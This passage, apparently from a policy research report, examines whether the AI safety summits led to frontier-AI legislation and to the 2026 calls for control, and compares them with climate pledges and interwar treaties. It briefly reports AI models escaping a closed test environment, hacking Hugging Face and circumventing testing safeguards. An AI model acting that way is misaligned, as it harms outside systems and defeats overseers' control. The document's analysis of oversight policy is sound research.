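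#### Borrowing and resemblance

The similarities in the table do not show that legislators copied the Seoul text. The better-documented source is the companies' own earlier frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the Seoul commitments to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement.

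Anthropic says the principles behind such voluntary standards "helped to inform" SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU code. Anthropic is claiming credit for its own idea, but Williams and Freund, who were critical of its new policy, go further and call the companies' frameworks a foundation for all three. Neither Anthropic nor Williams and Freund credit the summit.

The direct link between Seoul and the EU code is weaker. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* compares the commitments with the code's second draft, which required signatories to adopt, implement and share a "Safety and Security Framework". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds another parallel. The third draft mentioned reviews of whether companies follow their frameworks, and at Seoul companies had promised to keep their internal accountability under review. These similarities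 would also appear if the drafters of each text had read the same company policies.

Seoul's more plausible contribution was to spread the practice of writing frameworks. Three signatories had them before the summit, and nine more had them by March 2025. Some of the nine might have published anyway, but the commitments gave them a deadline and gave trackers a list of companies to check. Legislators can more easily require a practice that twelve companies already follow than one that only three do, and a company that has published a framework can't easily claim that it's impossible to write one.

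### Did the promises delay legislation?

Voluntary promises can also make a law look unnecessary, and the best evidence that the Seoul promises did so comes from Britain. When the companies announced their commitments, a reporter asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when it would push for mandatory ones. The department began its reply by saying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the commitments "a historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The reporter had also pointed to problems with an earlier voluntary promise. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Politico had reported in April that three had not yet given the British institute that access.

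This comes closer to passing the second test of normalization than either of the ministers' answers in Parliament, because the department answered a question about binding rules by pointing to something a summit had produced. But it was a press statement on the day of the announcement, when any government would praise its own deal, and it does not show that anyone delayed a bill because of the deal.

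Later events suggest other reasons for the British delay. During the 2024 election campaign, only weeks after companies made the Seoul commitments, Peter Kyle promised to "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, so the commitments had not persuaded him that a law was unnecessary. He became technology secretary that summer. By February 2025, TIME reports, the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI because it wanted to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

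Elsewhere, the promises did not prevent legislation. The EU's duties took effect fifteen months after Seoul, and California and New York passed laws requiring frameworks similar to those companies had promised. Opponents of federal regulation in the United States could already use China as an argument.

Critics also cited broken promises as a reason to legislate. PauseAI wanted to hold Google to its word partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation", and its British director told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". Britain had announced the commitments, but it still had no law requiring companies to keep them when its parliamentarians complained in a letter about Google's failure to meet them.

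## Whether the 2026 calls for control of frontier AI grew out of the summits

Governments left the word "risk" out of the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Seven months later, leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory tests of frontier models and asked states to consider an international body that could verify what others were doing. No summit declaration had gone that far. If the summits had kept limits possible, these demands should show traces of them. They do, mostly of Seoul, but the leaders themselves pointed to that summer's security incidents.

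### Évian, Geneva and Shanghai

G7 leaders met at Évian, France, on 15–17 June, a few days after the United States had cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI talks dealt with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and that the leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's scheme for developers to report on their practices, although ministers had marked an update to it a month earlier.

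On 6 and 7 July, all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had set up alongside its scientific panel. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global system of governance. The organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. In these, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that the New Delhi declaration's emphasis on access and skills reflected the wishes of many governments, not only those of India and the United States. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and growth. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

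China instead pursued a treaty. On 16 July, 29 countries signed one in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia joined, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, and Guterres attended the ceremony. Anne Bouverot had wanted the Paris summit to launch a World AI Organization, but the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed this one at China's own conference in 2025. It is the only initiative of these months that rests on a treaty, and the AI summits had no visible part in it. A treaty can create an organization without limiting anyone, and Chinese officials present this one as a way to cooperate on innovation.

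### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Google disclosed incidents of their own. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Four days later, Guterres answered that isolated voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

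The Call followed on 21 September, the day before leaders began speaking at the UN General Assembly. The copy in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries. The signatories made three demands:

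- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

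The most obvious omission from the summit declarations was verification, which means checking that other states or companies are doing what they promised. Katzke and Futerman preferred verification to public statements.

The wording is softer than some coverage suggests. Roytburg describes the leaders as urging "binding safety measures", but they did not ask for a treaty or promise any legislation. They listed mandatory testing among the things companies should do, although most signatories lead governments that could propose a law requiring it. They asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. Still, a leader who has signed a request for mandatory testing would find it awkward to argue against a bill that required it, whereas signing the New Delhi declaration would not create that difficulty.

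### Two days at the United Nations

Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). He compared people who warn about AI with people who had warned about global warming, and said that whoever masters the technology first will win. He had already called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media after Amodei's essay.

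On 23 September the Security Council discussed AI at a meeting France convened. Amodei proposed a narrow agreement that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and to notify each other of serious incidents. According to Xinhua, Altman asked for common ways to measure what models can do and for fast, accurate incident reporting.

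Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and argued for open-source models.

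None of the remarks in these two reports cites a summit declaration. Miliband's Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Kratsios's United States had endorsed its declaration, which warned of catastrophe. Under Schimmelfennig's theory of rhetorical entrapment, we would expect someone to remind the Americans of that warning. The speakers instead relied on the companies' own alarm. That may have been the better argument, since Trump had not endorsed the Bletchley declaration and had revoked Biden's AI safety order.

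### The November declaration

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Governments and companies signed the same text, whereas in Seoul they had signed separate ones.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but adds the company Sakana AI and four civil-society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Canada describes its list as still "being updated". Together, the two lists contain nine governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups. Neither list includes the United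 States, China, Google or Meta. The United States and China had not signed the Call either.

The signatories made commitments in three areas.

They promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them.

Developers promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Policymakers recognized that the law should settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

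**Incident reporting.** The signatories committed to information sharing and early-warning systems, and recognized the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents. They said they would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The November signatories promised to be able to shut down a model, a promise the companies at Seoul did not make. But they set no deadline and, unlike the Seoul companies, no threshold at which they must stop. The French group CeSIA thought the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

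Mistral's signature is a reason for caution, because in mid-2026 the company still had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. In November it signed new promises that cite the old ones.

Official copies of the text also differ on verification. In the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants wanted urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch copy matches it, but the Canadian copy leaves out verification, perhaps because Canada posted an earlier draft. No commitment in either version creates a way for one state to check on another, so very little of the Call's most ambitious demand remained seven weeks later.

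### A deadline for a global framework

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He spoke in Barbados at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

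The Barbados meeting revived a name that the main summit series had dropped after Bletchley. The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the meeting's document, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors that poorer countries could share. As in Geneva, the meeting linked safety with access. Governments that want limits on frontier AI will probably have to make concessions on access to get broad support.

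The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that members should use the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither body came out of the summits. The dialogue's May 2027 session falls within his deadline, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

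### What the drafters took from the summits

The table compares each of the Call's demands with the closest thing governments or companies had agreed to at an AI summit, and with what remained of that demand in November.

| Subject | Closest summit precedent | The Call, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Seoul companies promised to assess severe risks | Mandatory | Common framework for evaluation |
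| Outside evaluators | Seoul companies promised to explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | Independent, with sufficient access | Supported "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Seoul companies promised to "work toward information sharing" | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Information sharing and early warning |
| Thresholds | Seoul ministers planned to identify them | States would meet when models cross them | None |
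| Verification between states | None | An institution able to "enable verification" | A stated priority in two of three official copies |

The November text acknowledged the summits' contribution. It listed five efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation: the Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments at Seoul, the AI meeting at Évian, the Security Council meeting and the Call. Elsewhere it mentioned the network of AI safety institutes, which, like the companies' commitments, dates from Seoul.

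The 2026 calls did not mention the governments' own declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi. Macron's government left out even the statement it had drafted for its own summit in 2025. By late 2026, the useful results of the summits were a list of specific promises and a group of technical agencies, rather than the general political language that ministers had endorsed. This gives some support to the view that the summits kept open a route to control of frontier AI, but that route depends on work that could have gone on without most of the declarations.

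The Call is much harder to trace to the summits. Its signatories named none of them, and welcomed "recently launched initiatives" without saying which. They gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face attack. The second was that leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development.

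Seoul's ministers warned in 2024 that models might get around safeguards and evade human oversight. By 2026 models had done such things, and the leaders cited those events rather than the warning. Some of the leaders' terms, such as "frontier AI" and "thresholds", had appeared in summit texts, but AI companies used them before governments did. The shared vocabulary is therefore no better evidence of borrowing than the similarity between the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice.

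The list of signatories also suggests that the Call did not grow out of the summits. None of the four countries that had hosted an AI summit was on the list when the Call came out. Norway's and Finland's leaders head the list, and neither country had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Ten of the 20 countries on the list had endorsed it, but by 2026 so many governments had endorsed a summit text that some overlap was inevitable.

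Bengio is the clearest personal link between the summits and the 2026 calls. He leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and his organization signed the November declaration. But he was already one of the best-known researchers in the field before the summits, so governments might have turned to him anyway.

The Call fits the sceptics' prediction that demands for control would follow accidents and owe little to the summits. The November declaration fits it less well, because its drafters planned to use the existing institute network. An incident can persuade a government to act, but someone still has to know how to test a model, and the summits had helped develop that knowledge.

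### What the United States and China agreed with each other

Washington and Beijing stayed out of both texts but opened talks of their own. They had held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, which resulted from their presidents' meeting in San Francisco the same month as the Bletchley summit. No second round took place after Trump returned to office. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

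Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Such a protocol would restrain criminals and terrorists but would not limit what either government could build. The administration evidently did not object to international rules if it wrote them. Bessent said the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world".

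Competition over chips continued during the visit. The Fudan analysis cites a report that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. China disliked the conditions, which included a share of the revenue for the US government and testing in the United States. After the visit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

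The US and Chinese governments held their first AI exchange in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the same week as Trump's UN speech. Xi and Trump agreed to establish an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh of eight outcomes. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the visit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

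As of 17 November, the U.S.-China AI talks had not yet taken place. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted a channel for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

This channel may still matter more for racing than either of the texts the two countries declined to sign, because it connects the only two states with a realistic chance of leading. It also covers information sharing about incidents, the one subject nearly everyone raised in 2026. Participants at Évian discussed it, the Call's signatories and the companies' executives asked for it, and the November signatories promised it. This demand probably gained the widest support because governments can exchange warnings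 without giving up any ambition to lead.

China and the United States stayed out for different reasons. China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Fu's remark about cliques suggests that Beijing objected more to who was organizing the effort than to oversight itself. The United States rejected a global structure regardless of who organized it.

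### What refusing oversight cost Washington

The third test of normalization is whether openly racing now does less harm to a government's reputation. The United States suffered some harm in late 2026. Its allies acted without it, and American companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration that their government had not. The clearest example is Britain, which stayed out of the Paris statement along with the United States in February 2025 but signed without the Americans in November 2026. On this evidence, the United States was slightly more isolated than it had been at the Paris summit.

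It is harder to find anything the United States lost. In June, four months after Kratsios had rejected global governance in New Delhi, 34 other nations, more than signed the Call, joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, as Tanner and colleagues report. At the same meeting, ten new partners entered Pax Silica, the American-led technology alliance. They included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, whose leaders all signed the Call three months later. These leaders evidently saw no contradiction between joining an American technology bloc and asking for controls that the American government opposed.

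Those decisions came before Trump's UN speech, so they show only that the earlier refusals had few bad consequences. But Xi's state visit went ahead the day after the speech and produced an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Any slower consequences, such as foreign customers choosing other suppliers, would not be visible after ten weeks.

Critics of Washington mostly objected to its refusal of oversight. The signatories of the Call and of the November declaration did not object to states trying to lead in AI. Guterres came closest to objecting in September, when he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", but his warning concerns how states compete, not whether they should. France organized both the Security Council meeting and the November declaration, which Macron sponsored. Within a month of the declaration, on 2 December, France published a second Paris call,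 also sponsored by Macron, this time for European technological and industrial leadership, listed in Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

So wanting to lead seems to have been respectable in 2026, for France as much as for the United States. But the test requires that the penalty for saying so fell, and there is little sign that it did. American officials had spoken just as openly in 2022, before any summit, and their allies had not punished them then either, so there was almost no penalty for the declarations to reduce.

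Even Trump treated racing as something that needs some justification. In the same speech, he said that "we have to be careful" with AI. He promised that the United States would watch it closely through the Department of Justice and lead the world "safely and responsibly", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He would have had little reason to add this if he saw no harm in appearing reckless.

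## What climate pledges made alongside fossil-fuel expansion show

Climate diplomacy, which Trump cited to dismiss warnings about AI, is a useful comparison because researchers have compared what governments promised with what they did. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Many of them kept expanding their production of coal, oil and gas.

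### How far production plans exceed the pledges

The Production Gap Report, which began in 2019, measures this contradiction most directly. The Stockholm Environment Institute published the 2025 edition with two other research groups, according to Climate & Capitalism's *1.5º out of reach* (2025). The researchers add up the coal, oil and gas that governments plan or expect their countries to extract, then compare the total with scenarios that meet the Paris temperature goals.

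IISD's *Governments' Fossil Fuel Production Plans Continue to Steer World Further From Paris* (2025) reports that governments plan to produce 120 per cent more fossil fuel in 2030 than the 1.5°C scenarios allow, and 77 per cent more than the 2°C scenarios do. The gaps in the 2023 edition were 110 and 69 per cent, and the first edition also found a gap of about 120 per cent for 1.5°C. The researchers have updated their scenarios since then, so small changes mean little, but the gap has clearly not closed.

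According to the Production Gap Report's *2025 Report* (2025), planned coal output in 2030 is six times the level in the median 1.5°C scenario. Planned gas output is almost twice the level in that scenario, and planned oil output is about a third higher.

Slightly more than half of the gap between governments' fossil-fuel production plans for 2030 and the 1.5°C scenario comes from climate pledges that were too weak for the goal. The rest comes from plans that go beyond those pledges. The report estimates that the plans exceed what governments' own pledges imply by 35 per cent. If the 1.5°C scenario allows 100 units of fuel, governments plan to produce 220, while their pledges imply about 163.

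The plans may also overstate what countries will extract. Several exporters can each plan to supply the same customers, and global demand for coal, oil and gas may peak before 2030 under current policies.

An exporter can even expand production without breaking its pledge, because national targets under the Paris Agreement cover emissions inside a country's borders. The country that burns the fuel counts the emissions. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, is an example. The conference's president, Sultan Al Jaber, also ran the state oil company, ADNOC. In November 2022, ADNOC brought forward its target of 5 million barrels a day of oil capacity from 2030 to 2027. On 5 October 2023, eight weeks before the conference opened, it approved an offshore gas project designed to produce 1.5 billion cubic feet a day. At the conference, governments agreed to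 begin a transition away from fossil fuels.

This looks like organized hypocrisy, but it is weak evidence that the conference gave the Emirates political cover for expanding oil production. ADNOC had set its oil target a year earlier, and hosting drew critics' attention to its plans. Countries that weren't hosting had similar plans. Of the 20 major producers in the 2025 report, 17 planned to increase output of at least one fossil fuel by 2030, according to CarbonCopy's *Nations to produce 120% more fossil fuels in 2030 than needed* (2025).

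### How much the Paris Agreement reduced warming

Projected warming has fallen since 2015. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement that year, the world was heading for 3–3.5°C of warming this century, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). By 2025 the projection was 2.8°C under current policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if governments carried out their pledges for the next decade.

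The improvement has since stopped. In October 2026 UNEP again projected 2.8°C of warming under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Its projection for warming if countries meet their pledges rose to 2.6°C, partly because the previous year's estimate had still counted the American pledge. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, found that collective action had "essentially stalled" for five years.

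The pledges are also far too small to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require countries to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges would cut them by only 11–15 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, about half the rate of the previous quarter-century.

Analysts disagree about how much of this the Paris Agreement achieved. Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* estimates that projected warming has fallen from about 3.6°C to 2.7°C, and argues that the agreement drove national reforms that would not have happened otherwise. Climate Analytics campaigns for the 1.5°C limit, so it has a reason to defend the agreement, though it also criticizes exporters for approving new oil and gas projects.

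Pielke (2025), in *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, argues that the world was never heading for the most extreme outcomes. The older projections assumed an enormous expansion of coal, so replacing them with realistic ones improved the outlook without any change in policy. He looked instead at carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output and found that they fell no faster in the eight years after the Paris Agreement than in the eight years before.

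A statistical study by Jiang, Shi and Raftery is slightly more favourable. It projected emissions from population, income per person and carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output), and compared forecasts using data up to 2015 with forecasts that included the following decade. The Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* reports that the median projection of warming by 2100 fell only from 2.6°C to 2.4°C, but the chance of more than 3°C fell from 26 to 9 per cent. Economic growth more than offset the improvement in carbon intensity, so emissions still rose.

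*Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* reports that carbon intensity fell by about 3 per cent a year after 2015, compared with roughly 1 per cent a year from 1960 to 2015. The apparent conflict with Pielke probably comes mostly from the choice of baseline. If economies had already begun to decarbonize faster before 2015, a baseline starting in 1960 makes the agreement look more effective than one covering only the eight years before it. Pielke's shorter comparison is the better test of whether Paris sped up decarbonization, though it would miss the agreement's effect if decarbonization would otherwise have slowed.

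Many climate officials and experts believe the Paris Agreement made climate a higher national priority. For the OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, 70 government experts and 178 others compared the real world with one in which Paris had never existed. Policymakers rated how far they agreed that climate was a national priority, averaging 84 per cent for 2024 but only 50 to 60 per cent for the world without Paris. Respondents were more confident that Paris had strengthened targets than that it had reduced emissions. Many of them work on climate policy, and nobody can check their answers about an imagined world.

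*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, tried to estimate what states with climate commitments would have emitted without them, using a weighted average of emissions from states that made none. It found no measurable effect from the Paris Agreement or the earlier Kyoto Protocol, which had legally binding targets and penalties for missing them. This method would miss any benefit that reached every country at once, such as cheaper solar panels.

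But the same method found a sharp effect from the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The paper attributes the difference to enforcement. If a state misses its Paris target, the others can retaliate only by cutting their own emissions less, which hurts everybody. The Kigali Amendment is part of the Montreal Protocol, whose members can restrict trade with states that stay out or break the rules.

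The broader history of environmental goals is also discouraging. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) searched nearly 700 international agreements for goals that were specific, ambitious and not legally binding, like the 1.5°C limit. It found such goals in eight areas of environmental policy. The goals could have changed what governments did in only two of those areas, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer, and even there they mostly encouraged states that already wanted to act. By this definition, the AI declarations contain no aspirational goals, because none of them sets a specific target.

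### When courts take pledges seriously

Pledges have had clearer effects in court. The environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch government for doing too little about emissions, and in December 2019 the country's Supreme Court upheld an order to cut them by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The duty to protect people came from the European Convention on Human Rights, which is binding. The judges decided how much protection was enough partly by relying on UN climate conference decisions, which had repeatedly called for developed countries to make cuts of 25 to 40 per cent. The government had also planned a 30 per cent cut before lowering its target without a convincing scientific reason.

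This resembles rhetorical entrapment, except that the government faced a judge rather than embarrassment in front of its allies. The case depended on both a binding treaty and a number that governments had endorsed.

The International Court of Justice took a similar approach for the whole world on 23 July 2025, when its fifteen judges unanimously advised that states can be legally responsible for harming the climate, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports. Governments choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement, but the court said they must make their best efforts to achieve them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). States outside the climate treaties also have obligations under human rights law and customary international law.

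The opinion also covers the expansion that the Production Gap Report measures. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a state that fails to protect the climate, including by granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, may be committing "an internationally wrongful act". A country that licenses new oil fields may therefore be responsible under international law even if the oil is burned elsewhere.

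The judges also called 1.5°C the countries' "agreed primary temperature goal", although the treaty puts "well below 2°C" first. They relied on later conference decisions, in which governments had given the lower limit more weight. Those decisions helped settle what a binding treaty meant, which is one of the limited legal effects that non-binding texts can have.

National and international courts can use the opinion, though it is not binding and doesn't order anyone to close an oil field. They already had nearly 3,000 climate cases in some 60 countries, according to UNRIC's *Climate*. Someone suing over frontier AI could quote the Bletchley warning of catastrophe, but it contains no figure for a judge to enforce.

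### The failed pact in Antalya

The latest UN climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main political text. Turkey and Australia had proposed an "Antalya pact" that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

Accounts of the failure differ. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises on finance. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked language on fossil fuels and a larger group that refused a text without it. Neither account is neutral, since the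 parliament is an EU institution and Chatterjee and Kung were writing for the Third World Network, which supports developing countries' positions.

In either account, some governments preferred no pact to one weaker than what they had agreed in Dubai three years earlier. Governments at the AI summits have not defended the Bletchley warning in this way. Britain and the EU both rejected the Antalya pact, but nine months earlier they had endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though it did not mention risk.

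Their refusal protected the language but produced no new limit on fossil fuels. Governments adopted some narrower decisions. Outside the formal negotiations, about 80 countries backed a target for electricity to supply 35 per cent of consumers' energy by 2035.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Climate and AI give governments similar reasons to endorse a common goal and then work against it. A country that sells oil keeps the revenue, while the resulting warming affects everyone. A country that builds frontier AI would also keep much of the economic and military gain, while other countries would share the danger if it lost control of a model. The host of a climate or AI summit can also use it to gain prestige and attract investors.

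The institutions are very different, however.

| | UN climate process | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding treaty under which countries set their own targets | Non-binding declarations |
| National reports | Regular reports on emissions and progress | None |
| Common measure | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None |
| Pressure over time | Each new target should be at least as ambitious as the last | Later texts can drop earlier warnings |
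| Unfinished business | Returns automatically to the next agenda | Depends on the next host |
| A government that objects | Can block a decision | Can only withhold its endorsement |

The most important difference between climate and AI pledges may be that emissions have a common measure. The International Court of Justice found that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes. Nobody can do the same for a country's contribution to the risk of an AI catastrophe, so neither a government nor its critics can show whether it has kept a promise to reduce that risk.

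If researchers struggle to detect the effect on emissions of a climate treaty with national targets, regular reports and an agreed measure, the AI declarations, which have none of these, should achieve less.

Limits on frontier AI could in one way be easier to agree on than limits on emissions, because very few states and companies can build the most capable models. The conference paper on climate treaties argues that cooperation without targeted penalties works best in small groups, where each member can see that its own defection might ruin the effort. Rivals can also withhold chips and models from each other, a penalty of the kind the Paris Agreement lacks. So far the United States has used its chip controls to keep a lead and has not offered access in return for restraint.

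But one country that breaks its pledge could do far more damage with AI than with emissions. When a country misses its climate target, the world warms slightly more, and the others still benefit from their own cuts. If a country built an AI system that nobody could control, restraint elsewhere might not help. Climate negotiators have also had decades to correct weak targets, while frontier models change within months.

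Researchers could start to calculate a production gap for AI by adding up planned data centres and chips, as the climate report does with coal, oil and gas. But they would have no agreed safe level to compare the total with, because the ministers who promised risk thresholds at Seoul never set them.

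## What the Kellogg-Briand Pact and the Helsinki Final Act show

Two older agreements also lacked numerical limits, yet people later used them against governments that had signed them. States renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. Western and communist governments promised, among other things, to respect human rights in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Pact was a binding treaty with no means of enforcement, while the Final Act was not legally binding. The AI declarations have neither legal force nor enforcement, so lawyers could not use the Bletchley Declaration in some of the ways they used the Pact.

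### How officials used the Pact

Fifteen nations signed the Pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, and 65 states were parties by early 1933, according to *The World Outlaws War (1928)* (Barrett, 2018). The operative part of the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War (Kellogg-Briand Pact)* (1928) is two sentences long. Governments condemned war as a way of settling disputes, renounced it "as an instrument of national policy", and agreed to seek only peaceful solutions to any conflict between them.

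Several governments had already limited what they were giving up under the Pact. Sellars writes in *The Defence Response to the 'Crimes against Peace' Charge* that the US secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, insisted that each nation "alone is competent to decide" when it had to fight in self-defence. Britain reserved its freedom to act in "certain regions of the world", which it never publicly named, though an internal memorandum listed Egypt, Iraq, Persia and Afghanistan among them. The Pact contained no sanctions. If a state broke it, the only consequence was that the others were free to go to war against that state.

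Japan tested the Pact in September 1931, when it began seizing Manchuria, in north-east China. The following January, Kellogg's successor as US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, sent Japan and China identical notes. He wrote that the United States would not recognize "any situation, treaty or agreement" that came from breaking the Pact (Stimson 1932, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)*). In March the League of Nations told its members to take the same position. The policy, known as the Stimson Doctrine, did not stop Japan from completing its conquest.

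The law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro think the doctrine mattered anyway. In their 2017 book *The Internationalists*, they argue that the Pact began the shift to a world where states could no longer lawfully conquer each other. They defended the book against three reviewers in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019). Without recognition, they say, a conqueror could not easily sell what the land produced, or even get mail delivered there, so conquest became less worthwhile.

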